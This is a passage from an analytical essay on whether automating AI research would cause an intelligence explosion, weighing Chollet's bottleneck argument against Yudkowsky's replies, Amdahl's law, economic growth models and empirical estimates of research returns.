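# Chollet's bottleneck argument against an intelligence explosion, and the reply from full automation

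## Chollet's argument and the reply to it

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design still better ones, that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

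Good's inference depends on the assumptions that each new machine improves on the last by a worthwhile amount and that the rounds of improvement do not get slower and slower. Most of the later dispute is about these assumptions.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Someone can accept that this loop exists and still doubt an intelligence explosion, because the loop may run slowly or weaken. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms, data and training methods alone, without more hardware. This version gets particular attention because chip factories take years to build, while anyone can copy a program in moments. The preface to Naam's sceptical essay *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*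 (2026) describes belief in a fast takeoff as widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety.

### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The essay drew a lot of criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which reproduces much of Chollet's text.

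Chollet argues that a brain solves problems only together with a body, an environment, an upbringing and a stock of tools, so improving the brain alone cannot raise intelligence without limit, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not raise a factory line's output. He points to people with very high IQs, who do not solve problems or gain power in proportion to their scores. In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he added that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that many similarly gifted people probably never get that chance. These human examples are thin evidence about machines because, as Yudkowsky points out, Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's and did not run 10,000 times faster.

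Chollet then turns from individuals to civilisation. He argues that no single person could build a superhuman AI; it takes many people over a long time, using books, mathematics, computers and the internet. The ability to design AI therefore already lies mostly in shared tools, which people already use to make better tools. "The recursive loop has been in action for a long time", he writes, and better brains would not change its character any more than earlier inventions did. He even claims that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". The case for automating research depends on that claim being false.

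A bottleneck is an input or step that limits the speed of the whole process however much the rest improves. Chollet uses this idea to explain why the old loop has not produced runaway improvement. When one part of a system improves itself, other parts "will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks", and opposing forces arise. His examples of such loops are robots that make better robots, empires that use their conquests to conquer more, and investors whose money earns more money. He also argues that communication gets harder, because a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, and that as knowledge accumulates, newcomers need longer training and specialize more narrowly. He concludes that such systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice" and instead improve linearly or along an S-curve, which climbs and then flattens.

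His main evidence is science, which he regards as possibly the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI. In the essay, he estimates that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics is not advancing much faster than it did in 1920, and that medicine has improved linearly for decades on nearly every measure. (His 2012 essay, "The Singularity is not coming", had already made this point at length.) In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he stressed that the number of scientists and their computing resources have grown exponentially, so science has used exponentially more resources to make the same yearly progress. He cites work by Michael Nielsen that asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries over the past 100 to 150 years. The ratings were flat over time in physics, biology and medicine. Chollet's explanation is that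 the first people in a field find the easy results, and their successors need more colleagues, more years of study and more expensive equipment to find anything equally significant.

That is decent evidence that discoveries get harder. It is weaker evidence of a limit on progress, partly because whether progress looks linear depends on the measure. The history of computing looks steady if one counts great ideas and exponential if one counts calculations per dollar. In the same interview, Chollet also gives a second explanation, which is in tension with the first. He suggests that spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear because the research community expects linear progress. If so, a laboratory that kept adding effort might well progress faster.

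Chollet claimed less in conversation with Fridman than in the title of his essay. He said the argument is "not like a mathematical proof of anything", that people can speed up any problem-solving process, and that something like exponential growth is probably possible, to some extent, within a single narrow field. He illustrated the argument with an imaginary device that measures its own acceleration and adds thrust in proportion. Air friction limits its top speed. Without air, it would reach another limit, perhaps the speed of light. The example supports his claim that there is always another bottleneck, but it also shows that the next one can be very far away, since light travels about a million times faster than an airliner.

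Chollet's recent work is in slight tension with the 2017 essay, though it doesn't contradict it. In March 2026 he discussed his research in an episode of Lightcone's podcast, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of the conversation, he expects artificial general intelligence by about 2030, and his laboratory, Ndea, wants to take humans out of the loop of continuous improvement. A system could improve itself without human help and still do so at a steady pace. But an engineer who wants people out of the loop presumably thinks they slow it down, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck.

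### Yudkowsky's answers

In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky judges only whether Chollet's arguments are valid. He says that he is not making the whole case for an explosion, and that an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument. So even where his objections succeed, they do not show that an explosion is likely.

He accepts that self-improving loops are everywhere but replies that they differ enormously in speed. In a nuclear weapon, neutrons release more neutrons. This is a positive feedback loop in the same broad sense as investing, but it runs much faster than human neurons fire. We therefore can't infer much from slow loops about a loop that runs inside transistors. This seems right, but it leaves open whether AI research is a fast loop.

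Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents deliberately work around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why economic growth did not end in 1200 for lack of wheat. He accepts that physical limits exist but points out that they can be very high. A supernova's heat is finite, yet no fireproof suit would protect someone from it. He also thinks that some of the frictions Chollet lists are specific to humans rather than inherent in research. For example, every newborn has to learn from scratch, while software can copy what it has learned. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum, which Yudkowsky attributes to how little information human speech can carry between brains.

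The reply's counterexample to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially is world GDP. It has grown exponentially, which required every necessary input either to keep up or to fall out of use. This refutes Chollet's unqualified claim. His own account of science even presupposes exponential economic growth, because something has to fund the exponentially growing research budgets it describes.

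The GDP figures give much less support to the idea of an explosion. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, and that doubling time never gets shorter. The figures also don't show that research stays equally easy. If the number of scientists grew exponentially over the same period, as Chollet says, each further percentage point of growth may have taken more research than the one before, so both men can be right about their own graphs.

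Yudkowsky "broadly" agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, and he allows that physics may be running out of things to find. He blames the linear pace on "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot", a fault he would not expect in a single unified agent, but he offers no evidence for this diagnosis in the reply. Automated researchers could escape the slowdown if institutions cause it, but they will face the same difficulty if ideas are getting harder to find.

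The part of Yudkowsky's reply that bears most on the later debate is a thought experiment in which AI researchers run 1,000 times faster in a simulated world, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress, measured by an outside clock, might speed up by a factor of 50 instead of 1,000, since the researchers would need smaller experiments that finish sooner. He also guesses that computers 1,000 times faster, in the research environment of 2017, would speed up progress by at most a factor of five. Neither guess is based on data, but in making them Yudkowsky concedes that Chollet's bottlenecks are real and estimates their size, which moves the argument forward more than anything else in the exchange.

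### From faster people to full automation

The usual case for an explosion today is a later and sharper form of that thought experiment. In place of faster people it puts full automation, the state in which AI does every task in AI research and development, so that no step waits for a human. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes systems "capable of fully building their own successors". Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives the inference in brief before disputing where it leads: each generation of model will be better at building its successor than the last, so automating all of AI research and development could rapidly bring exponential growth in capability. Spelled out as premises, the argument runs:

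1. Past loops contained humans, whose thinking speed is fixed and whose number grows slowly.
2. A fully automated loop has no such step, and its workforce grows with its own output.
3. The steps that remain can also be shortened or avoided.

The premise about humans is hard to deny, since every loop on Chollet's list, from robot factories to empires, includes people. This weakens the analogy with science in particular. Universities take many years to train new physicists, at a pace that depends on budgets and birth rates, and a discovery in quantum mechanics does not itself produce any. In an automated laboratory, a method that halves the computing power needed to run each AI researcher allows twice as many to work on the same chips almost immediately. Chollet's flat graph covers a period when the scientific workforce grew for reasons other than its own discoveries, so it is not conclusive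 evidence of what happens when each advance enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one.

The premise about the automated loop is nearly true by definition, at least in saying that no human step remains. Whether and when a company reaches full automation is an empirical question. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of a loop without people is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go from scratch by playing against itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days. It shows how fast a program can improve when no step waits for a person. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can play a game to the end and score it without error almost immediately, so hardly any slow step was left. People had also designed the learning method, and the program did not change it.

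AI research depends on slow steps besides the researchers' own work, including long training runs, experiments that compete for limited compute, data collection, and chip manufacturing. Some of these steps are serial, meaning that each must finish before the next can begin, so adding workers does not shorten the wait. Chollet's 2017 argument still applies here, because automating the researchers makes some other part of the system the bottleneck. The dispute is therefore now about whether the remaining steps can be shortened, and by how much.

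Recent disagreements follow this line. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes one camp that expects an explosion within a year of automating the research, and another that expects further obstacles to slow progress considerably. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* names three conditions for runaway improvement: the loop is closed, each model brings bigger gains than the one before, and the loop keeps running without losing efficiency to friction. It predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. The third condition seems too strict, because a loop can lose something to friction on every round and still accelerate if each round adds more than friction takes away.

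### What a fixed step costs

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the cost of a step that does not get faster:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Here s is the share of the original time spent on steps nobody speeds up, and k is the speed-up of everything else. If the original time is 1, the fixed steps still take s, and the rest, which used to take 1 − s, now takes (1 − s)/k. Dividing the old time by the new time gives an overall speed-up of 1/(s + (1 − s)/k). As k grows, (1 − s)/k shrinks towards zero, so the overall speed-up approaches 1/s but never exceeds it.

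In the formula, Yudkowsky's guess corresponds to k = 1,000 and a speed-up of 50, which gives an s of about 1.9%. About one week in each year of research would then be waiting that faster minds cannot shorten, and even infinitely fast researchers would speed up progress only about 53 times.

His guess about faster computers conflicts with the guess about faster researchers if the research schedule is fixed. For a thousandfold improvement in computers to bring a fivefold speed-up, computing would have to fill about 80% of research time, but the guess about faster researchers implies that human thinking fills 98% of it. The two guesses are consistent only if researchers change how they work, planning more and running fewer experiments when they think faster, and trying more things with less deliberation when their computers are faster. Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, so a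 laboratory that reorganises itself around whatever has become faster can do better than the formula predicts from the old schedule.

The law is more useful where a step really is fixed. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop the successor to an AI system, and three of those months go to a training run that nobody can shorten and that must follow the other work. The fixed share is 3/12, or 25%.

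| Speed-up of the other work | Months for the other work | Length of the whole cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 12 months | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.9 | 3.9 months | 3.1 |
| 100 times | 0.09 | 3.09 months | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 0.009 | 3.009 months | just under 4 |

Making researchers 1,000 times faster instead of 10 times faster saves less than a month. However capable they become, the cycle gets at most four times faster. The argument requires *full* automation for the same reason. If people keep a tenth of the work and do it at their present speed, the whole process can get at most ten times faster.

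The limit of four training runs a year holds only while each run takes three months. If the automated researchers find a training method that needs half the compute, a run on the same machines takes six weeks and the limit rises to eight. If they shorten the run to one month, it rises to twelve. They might also train smaller models, or begin designing the next system before the current run ends. But a company that has halved the compute a run needs may prefer to use the saving to train a larger model, which would bring the run back to three months.

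All of this concerns the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Amdahl's law does not limit how much better the successor is. Progress could still accelerate with generations stuck at three months if each brought a larger gain than the last, and it could still slow down with one-week generations if the gains shrank quickly enough.

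## What growth models predict once no step needs a human

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), five years before his better-known essay, Chollet tried to work out how much successive improvements add and how quickly they follow each other. He built two small models, one of a scientific field and one of an AI that rewrites its own code.

### Chollet's 2012 model

Chollet imagines a field with 100 possible discoveries and assigns each one an impact and a required effort at random, between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each takes whichever remaining discoveries yield the most impact for those points. Over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that impact falls exponentially from one researcher to the next, so a field needs exponentially more researchers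 to keep a steady pace.

He then applies this rule to the AI. The more the AI knows, the faster it makes its next discovery, but each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor. If each is worth 20% less, the series 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … never exceeds 5, so the AI's total knowledge stays below five times what its first discovery gave it, and its speed levels off too. From then on, each discovery takes about as long as the one before but is worth 20% less, so the rate of progress falls towards zero.

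This result follows from assuming that the pool of discoveries is finite and that their value shrinks geometrically. Chollet acknowledges the first assumption. He writes that an infinite supply would make progress proportional to effort, in which case an AI whose effort rises with its knowledge would accelerate. He also allows that a large enough pool could produce exponential progress at first. This is a major concession, because a millionfold improvement would count as an intelligence explosion even if progress then stopped.

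An obvious objection is that new fields keep opening up, as computing did after the transistor. Chollet treats such paradigm shifts as another finite pool, so his answer relies on the same assumption the objection challenges. He had no data on the size of either pool, and he told readers to take the model as something they had read "on a random blog".

His simulation doesn't support geometric shrinkage. Impact drops by 61% from the first researcher to the second but by only 21% from the second to the third, whereas a geometric series would drop by the same percentage each time. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, which would give 801, 1,133 and 1,387.

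If knowledge grows with the square root of total effort, an AI with twice the knowledge gains half as much from each unit of effort. If it also puts in twice as much effort, it progresses at a constant rate. So Chollet's own numbers point to steady progress until the pool runs low, which is closer to his 2017 conclusion than to the stagnation he predicted in 2012. If the value of discoveries fell any more slowly, the AI's progress would accelerate.

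### The standard growth equation

Economists usually replace the finite pool with a supply of ideas that never runs out but keeps getting harder to use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies an equation with this assumption to AI. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

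dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is software quality, or how much AI capability a given amount of compute yields, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research labour. The exponent λ describes the returns to more labour. Doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, which is less than two if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) · E^λ, so each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β unless labour increases to compensate.

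While humans do the research, E grows for reasons that have little to do with A. Suppose it grows at a steady rate n. If A grows very fast, the rising difficulty outruns the additional labour and growth slows down. If A grows very slowly, labour gets ahead and growth speeds up. The growth rate g settles where the two effects cancel, at βg = λn, which gives

g = (λ/β) · n = r · n

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. If labour grows by 10% a year, software quality, A, ends up growing by about 5% a year when r is 0.5 and by about 20% a year when r is 2. In both cases, a graph of log A against time ends up as a straight line.

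Chollet observes that a growing workforce has produced steady progress. This fits any value of r, as long as equally significant discoveries improve A by the same percentage, so it can't settle whether automated research would speed up. Finding r requires comparing the rate of progress with the growth rate of the workforce, and expert ratings of significance don't have a unit that would allow this.

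Full automation changes the equation because labour now depends on A. Chan and colleagues set E = kA, where k is a constant. Better software that makes automated researchers cheaper to run enlarges the workforce in proportion. When it makes each researcher more capable instead, they have to assume that the gain is worth a proportional increase in numbers, which they call "potentially questionable". Putting kA in place of E gives

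growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

where c = k^λ. The growth rate now rises along with A if λ is larger than β, in other words if r is above 1. Below 1, each improvement makes the next one harder to find by more than it enlarges the workforce.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Its historical example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million. The next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A larger population meant more people farming and more people thinking of better ways to farm. Contrary to Chollet's general claim, this loop accelerated for most of two thousand years even though it had humans at every step. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

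The table shows what the equation implies after full automation if λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year. The values of r are only illustrations.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

When r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 3.4 years. Whether r is above or below 1 determines what happens eventually, but the first ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take only about four times as long when r is 0.8 as when it is 1.25.

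Automation could change a lot even if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's, while leading companies employ thousands. Such a jump in E would speed up progress immediately, but with r below 1 the speed-up would then fade.

### Two meanings of "linear"

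A forecast of "linear" progress in this model can mean that either log A or A rises in a straight line. If log A does, A grows by a constant percentage, which under full automation requires r = 1. If A does, dA/dt is constant. Since dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), this requires β = 1 + λ, which makes r at most one half when λ is no more than 1. The square-root pattern in Chollet's simulation is an example, with λ = 1 and β = 2. In the table, a thousandfold improvement takes ten years if log A grows linearly and about a thousand years if A does.

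In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses chess to show how much the choice of scale matters. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of winning. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. So the same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and it isn't clear that either is the right description.

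The choice is less arbitrary for self-improving AI, because research labour has to be proportional to the A in E = kA. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the efficiency of running the AI would. This fixes the scale in principle but is hard to apply, because even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

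### How long each round takes

The equation assumes that every small improvement starts to help immediately, but an improved AI system can't contribute until it exists. Ord compares this with the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. A continuous equation describes steps that short well, but many of the steps in AI development last months.

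Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A². After successive rounds, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows much faster than exponentially but is still finite after every round. The corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity in the time of a single round. If generation time has a minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity in finite time.

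Ord proves that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- **The Zeno condition:** generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Halving the length of each round is enough. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are not, because their total grows without limit.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the improvements add up to more than any fixed limit. They may get smaller, as long as they don't shrink too quickly.

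Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for missing the other. Chollet's self-improving AI of 2012 fails both, because its improvements add up to a finite total and its discoveries stop getting faster once its speed levels off.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but the gains from this would probably run out soon if the underlying model stayed the same. Better methods for the main training run take months to pay off, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would pass through four phases:

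1. Humans do the research, and A grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so A grows faster than exponentially.
3. Generation time reaches its floor, and A grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. A nears some upper limit and levels off.

This sequence assumes that each round improves A by the same percentage. If each round instead added the same amount to A, A would grow linearly after the floor.

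Suppose each round improves A by 50% and the rounds shorten from twelve months to one. A then grows about 130-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold. On a graph of log A, the human phase and the machine phase are both straight lines, so progress could be "linear" in this sense before and after an intelligence explosion.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to reach infinity, so his theorem is a weak argument against an explosion in the ordinary sense. Measurements can't establish that either condition holds, because both concern the whole endless series of rounds, and a few years of rising growth rates can't show that the rise would continue.

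### How many researchers can work at once

The standard equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. With λ below 1, each additional researcher helps less, but a large enough workforce can still make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, finds this implausible. The paper's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

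He therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing research among workers, coordinating them and combining their results. Useful research labour is then the smaller of the labour available and the labour these tools can put to use. If a company can run ten million automated researchers but coordinate only 100,000, software that lets it run twenty million adds no useful research labour until coordination improves.

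The forecast now depends on how fast this ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research labour, the standard forecast is unchanged.
- If it rises more slowly than the labour supply but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it accelerate indefinitely.

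An r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs, but no longer sufficient. It is hard to determine from historical data what else is needed. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, and if so, the data contain little evidence of the ceiling.

Trammell sees two sources of the ceiling in AI research. Experiments contain serial steps, which more compute does not shorten. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. He expects the switch to AI systems to bring a large one-time gain in this coordination, because they can copy and share what they know. But identical copies have the same blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

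Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. This would show when additional agents stop helping. Without such results, his argument is mainly a reason to distrust precise dates. The ceiling could be so high that it hardly affects the first thousandfold improvement.

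### When some steps still need people

Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold when people keep a tenth of the work, but the limit rises if their share shrinks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli models research that AI never fully automates, though the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking as A rises.

In the strictest case, no amount of work on one task makes up for neglecting another. Even then, if each doubling of A halves the human share, the share falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, while the limit on research speed rises from 10 times to 20 and then 40. Research can therefore keep accelerating even though people always have some work left to do.

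Tadepalli shows that an explosion then needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Automated researchers must need less compute to run, so that more of them fit on the same chips, and they must become able to do a wider range of tasks. For each requirement, a return has to exceed 1, as with r. Efficiency gains alone would leave huge numbers of automated researchers waiting for people to finish the remaining tasks, while with capability gains alone, the same compute would have to cover more tasks. The model includes only the compute that runs the automated researchers, not what they need for experiments and training.

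Feedback through hardware makes acceleration easier. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain that the r values of separate loops add up. Suppose research labour grows by 10% a year, and that r is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip technology. Software then improves by 7% a year and chips by 6%. The number of AI researchers depends on both, so it grows by about 13%, more than the 10% that produced the improvements. Growth therefore accelerates, although neither loop would be enough alone.

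*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in the others more productive. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and just 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. The result still holds when some tasks resist automation, provided that the rest are automated fast enough.

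This weakens the claim that an explosion requires *full* automation everywhere, but the result depends heavily on the proviso. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, say the result could happen "in principle" but that data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much they will hold back the rest. The six-year figure also calls for caution because, as Ord argues, growth can reach infinity on schedule only if the time for a round of improvement shrinks towards zero. That is least believable for hardware, where a round can include building a factory.

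## What past AI progress implies about diminishing returns, compute and data

In the long run, software quality (A) grows r times as fast as human research labour, so researchers can estimate r before full automation by dividing the growth rate of A by that of research labour. They usually measure A by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

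### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI in 2025. Chan and colleagues rely on these figures and give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

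To show what such numbers would mean after full automation, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. The next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Progress is ten times faster after 8.5 doublings. If the first one takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of today's pace, nine doublings take

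4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At the tenfold speed-up, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. But the same sum extended to infinitely many doublings comes to only 19 months, so the equation implies infinite progress two months later. Some limit on generation time would presumably matter well before that. In another respect the example is cautious, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump when millions of automated researchers begin work.

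If λ is 1.40, progress linear in A would require a β of 2.40. That is more than twice the estimate, and it implies an r of 0.58, which only the interval for reinforcement learning includes. Progress linear in log A would require an r of 1, which the intervals for reinforcement learning and computer vision both include. Past AI progress is therefore decent evidence against the stronger reading of Chollet's claim and much weaker evidence against the milder one.

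The λ estimate of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at 1 or below. If r stays the same, lowering λ to 1 extends the 17 months to 23, and lowering it to 0.6 extends them to about three years. Research still accelerates in both cases, but the date depends heavily on λ, which the data estimate only very imprecisely.

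The measure of labour is also rough. Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed ideas. This distorts r only if the number of people left out grew at a different rate from the number counted, in which case the estimate could be too high or too low.

Growth in compute is a more serious problem, since it probably pushes the estimates up. Laboratories had more compute for experiments every year, so some of the progress that the method credits to researchers may have come from the extra compute. Some algorithms also bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings fairly small gains unless a developer has a lot of compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r would be lower if compute stopped growing. They also point out that most estimates leave out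 improvements made after the main training run, and that including these would raise r.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count both compute and people as research inputs. They assume total research effort has tripled each year. Efficiency has also roughly tripled each year, so they get an r of about 1. The table applies their method to the other efficiency estimates they list. Pre-training is the main training run, before developers refine the model for particular uses.

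| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pre-training at small scale | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | pre-training at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3 times | pre-training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | all software improvements | 1.1 |
| 10 times | all software improvements | 2.1 |

The choice of published efficiency estimate alone can move r from well below 1 to well above it, even if everyone agrees on λ and on how to count researchers.

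Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure. He mainly uses the compute needed to run a model, rather than to train it, at a fixed level of performance. Efficiency has a return of 1.07 on this measure, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The return on capability is 3.45, though its interval also includes values below 1. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because it reflects input ranges he chose to span the published evidence. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all his other inputs combined.

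### Forecasts built on these estimates

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an early forecast of this kind in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They started from an estimate that r was 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4, and concluded that r is probably above 1. Central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Even with an r of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year if the first doubling after full automation took a month.

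Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned this into probabilities a few months later. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they give about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. These figures are conditional on full automation. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, every one of them as capable as the human and thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks. Three assumptions do most of the work:

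| Assumption | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r just after full automation | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for software to improve before it reaches its limits | a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ | a factor of 10¹¹ |

The forecast of three years of AI progress in one year depends relatively little on r. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. At the median initial speed-up of 8, a laboratory would make that much software progress within a year even if its pace never rose again. Ten years of overall progress in one would take an average speed-up of 20, so the 20% figure for that forecast depends much more on r and the distance to the limits. The estimate of the initial speed-up rests on surveys and simple models.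 For instance, when five researchers were asked how much faster AI progress as a whole would be, their answers ranged from 2 to 20.

The median r of 1.2 comes from adjusting the 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden double that figure because more efficient training also makes models more capable, and raise it to about 4 for improvements made after pre-training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware makes available. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen as software nears its limits.

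The cut in r from 4 to 3 looks too small, because Davidson and Houlden's model gives labour and compute equal weight in research. If both inputs grew at the same rate in the past, holding compute fixed should halve r to 2, and the remaining steps would then bring it to about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and that growth in compute has not increased the number of such experiments. They may be right, but whether their central case speeds up or slows down after the initial jump depends on this judgement.

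### Whether compute would hold research back

The need for compute to run experiments is probably the strongest remaining version of Chollet's bottleneck argument, because a company can copy automated researchers but not chips. Economists often describe how far one input can stand in for another with this formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily more labour makes up for a lack of compute. If K and L both start at 1, ρ is negative, and L grows while K stays fixed, then L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). When ρ is −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with α as the fixed share. The table uses α = 0.5.

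| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | no limit |

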